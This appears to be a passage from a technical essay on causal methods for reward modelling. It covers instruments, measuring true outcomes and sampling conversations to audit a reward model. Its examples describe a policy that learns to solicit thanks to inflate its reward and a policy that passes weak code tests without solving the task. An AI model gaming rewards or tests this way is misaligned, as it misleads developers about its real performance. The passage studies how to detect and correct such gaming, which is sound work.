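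*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes another use of randomisation. Response templates would be assigned at random and used as an instrument to estimate how an answer's quality affects people's true preferences. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment, which here is the answer's quality. But the suggested templates constrain format independently of content, so they don't change quality and are unsuitable as an instrument for it. Random formats would be more useful in training pairs, to stop the reward model from relying on format.

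### Measuring the outcome itself

The most direct remedy is to use G as the reward. If the policy then raises S without changing X, its average reward stays the same. Developers don't need to identify the signal or know which way the causal arrows point. The rewards for calibrated confidence worked similarly, by checking each answer against the facts.

Developers have to measure outcomes in the conversations of the policy they are training. Outcomes from old conversations aren't enough, because the reward model in the linear example was trained on true outcomes and still learned to rely on the signal. The outcome measures suggested earlier for a trial can be slow or expensive, and a policy may learn to pass weak tests of its code without solving the problem. The measured outcome also includes the noise e, which the policy can't affect, so training needs more conversations to average it out.

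If measuring every conversation would cost too much, developers can check a random sample. Random selection avoids the need for propensity weights, provided they can learn the outcome for everyone they select. For the policy that learned to get thanks from every user, the reward model predicts a success rate of 86%, but the true rate is 50%. With 100 checked conversations, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so this 36-point gap would be obvious. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 780 conversations.

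Adding these checked conversations to the training data would do much less to correct the reward model. The old logs contained 350 conversations with thanks, of which 300 succeeded. Adding 100 more, of which 50 succeeded, would lower the score for thanks only from 86% to 78%. Conversations without thanks would still score 31%, so the policy would still gain by asking for thanks. The developers would do better to use the sample to detect the problem, and to hide the thanks from the reward model when they retrain it.
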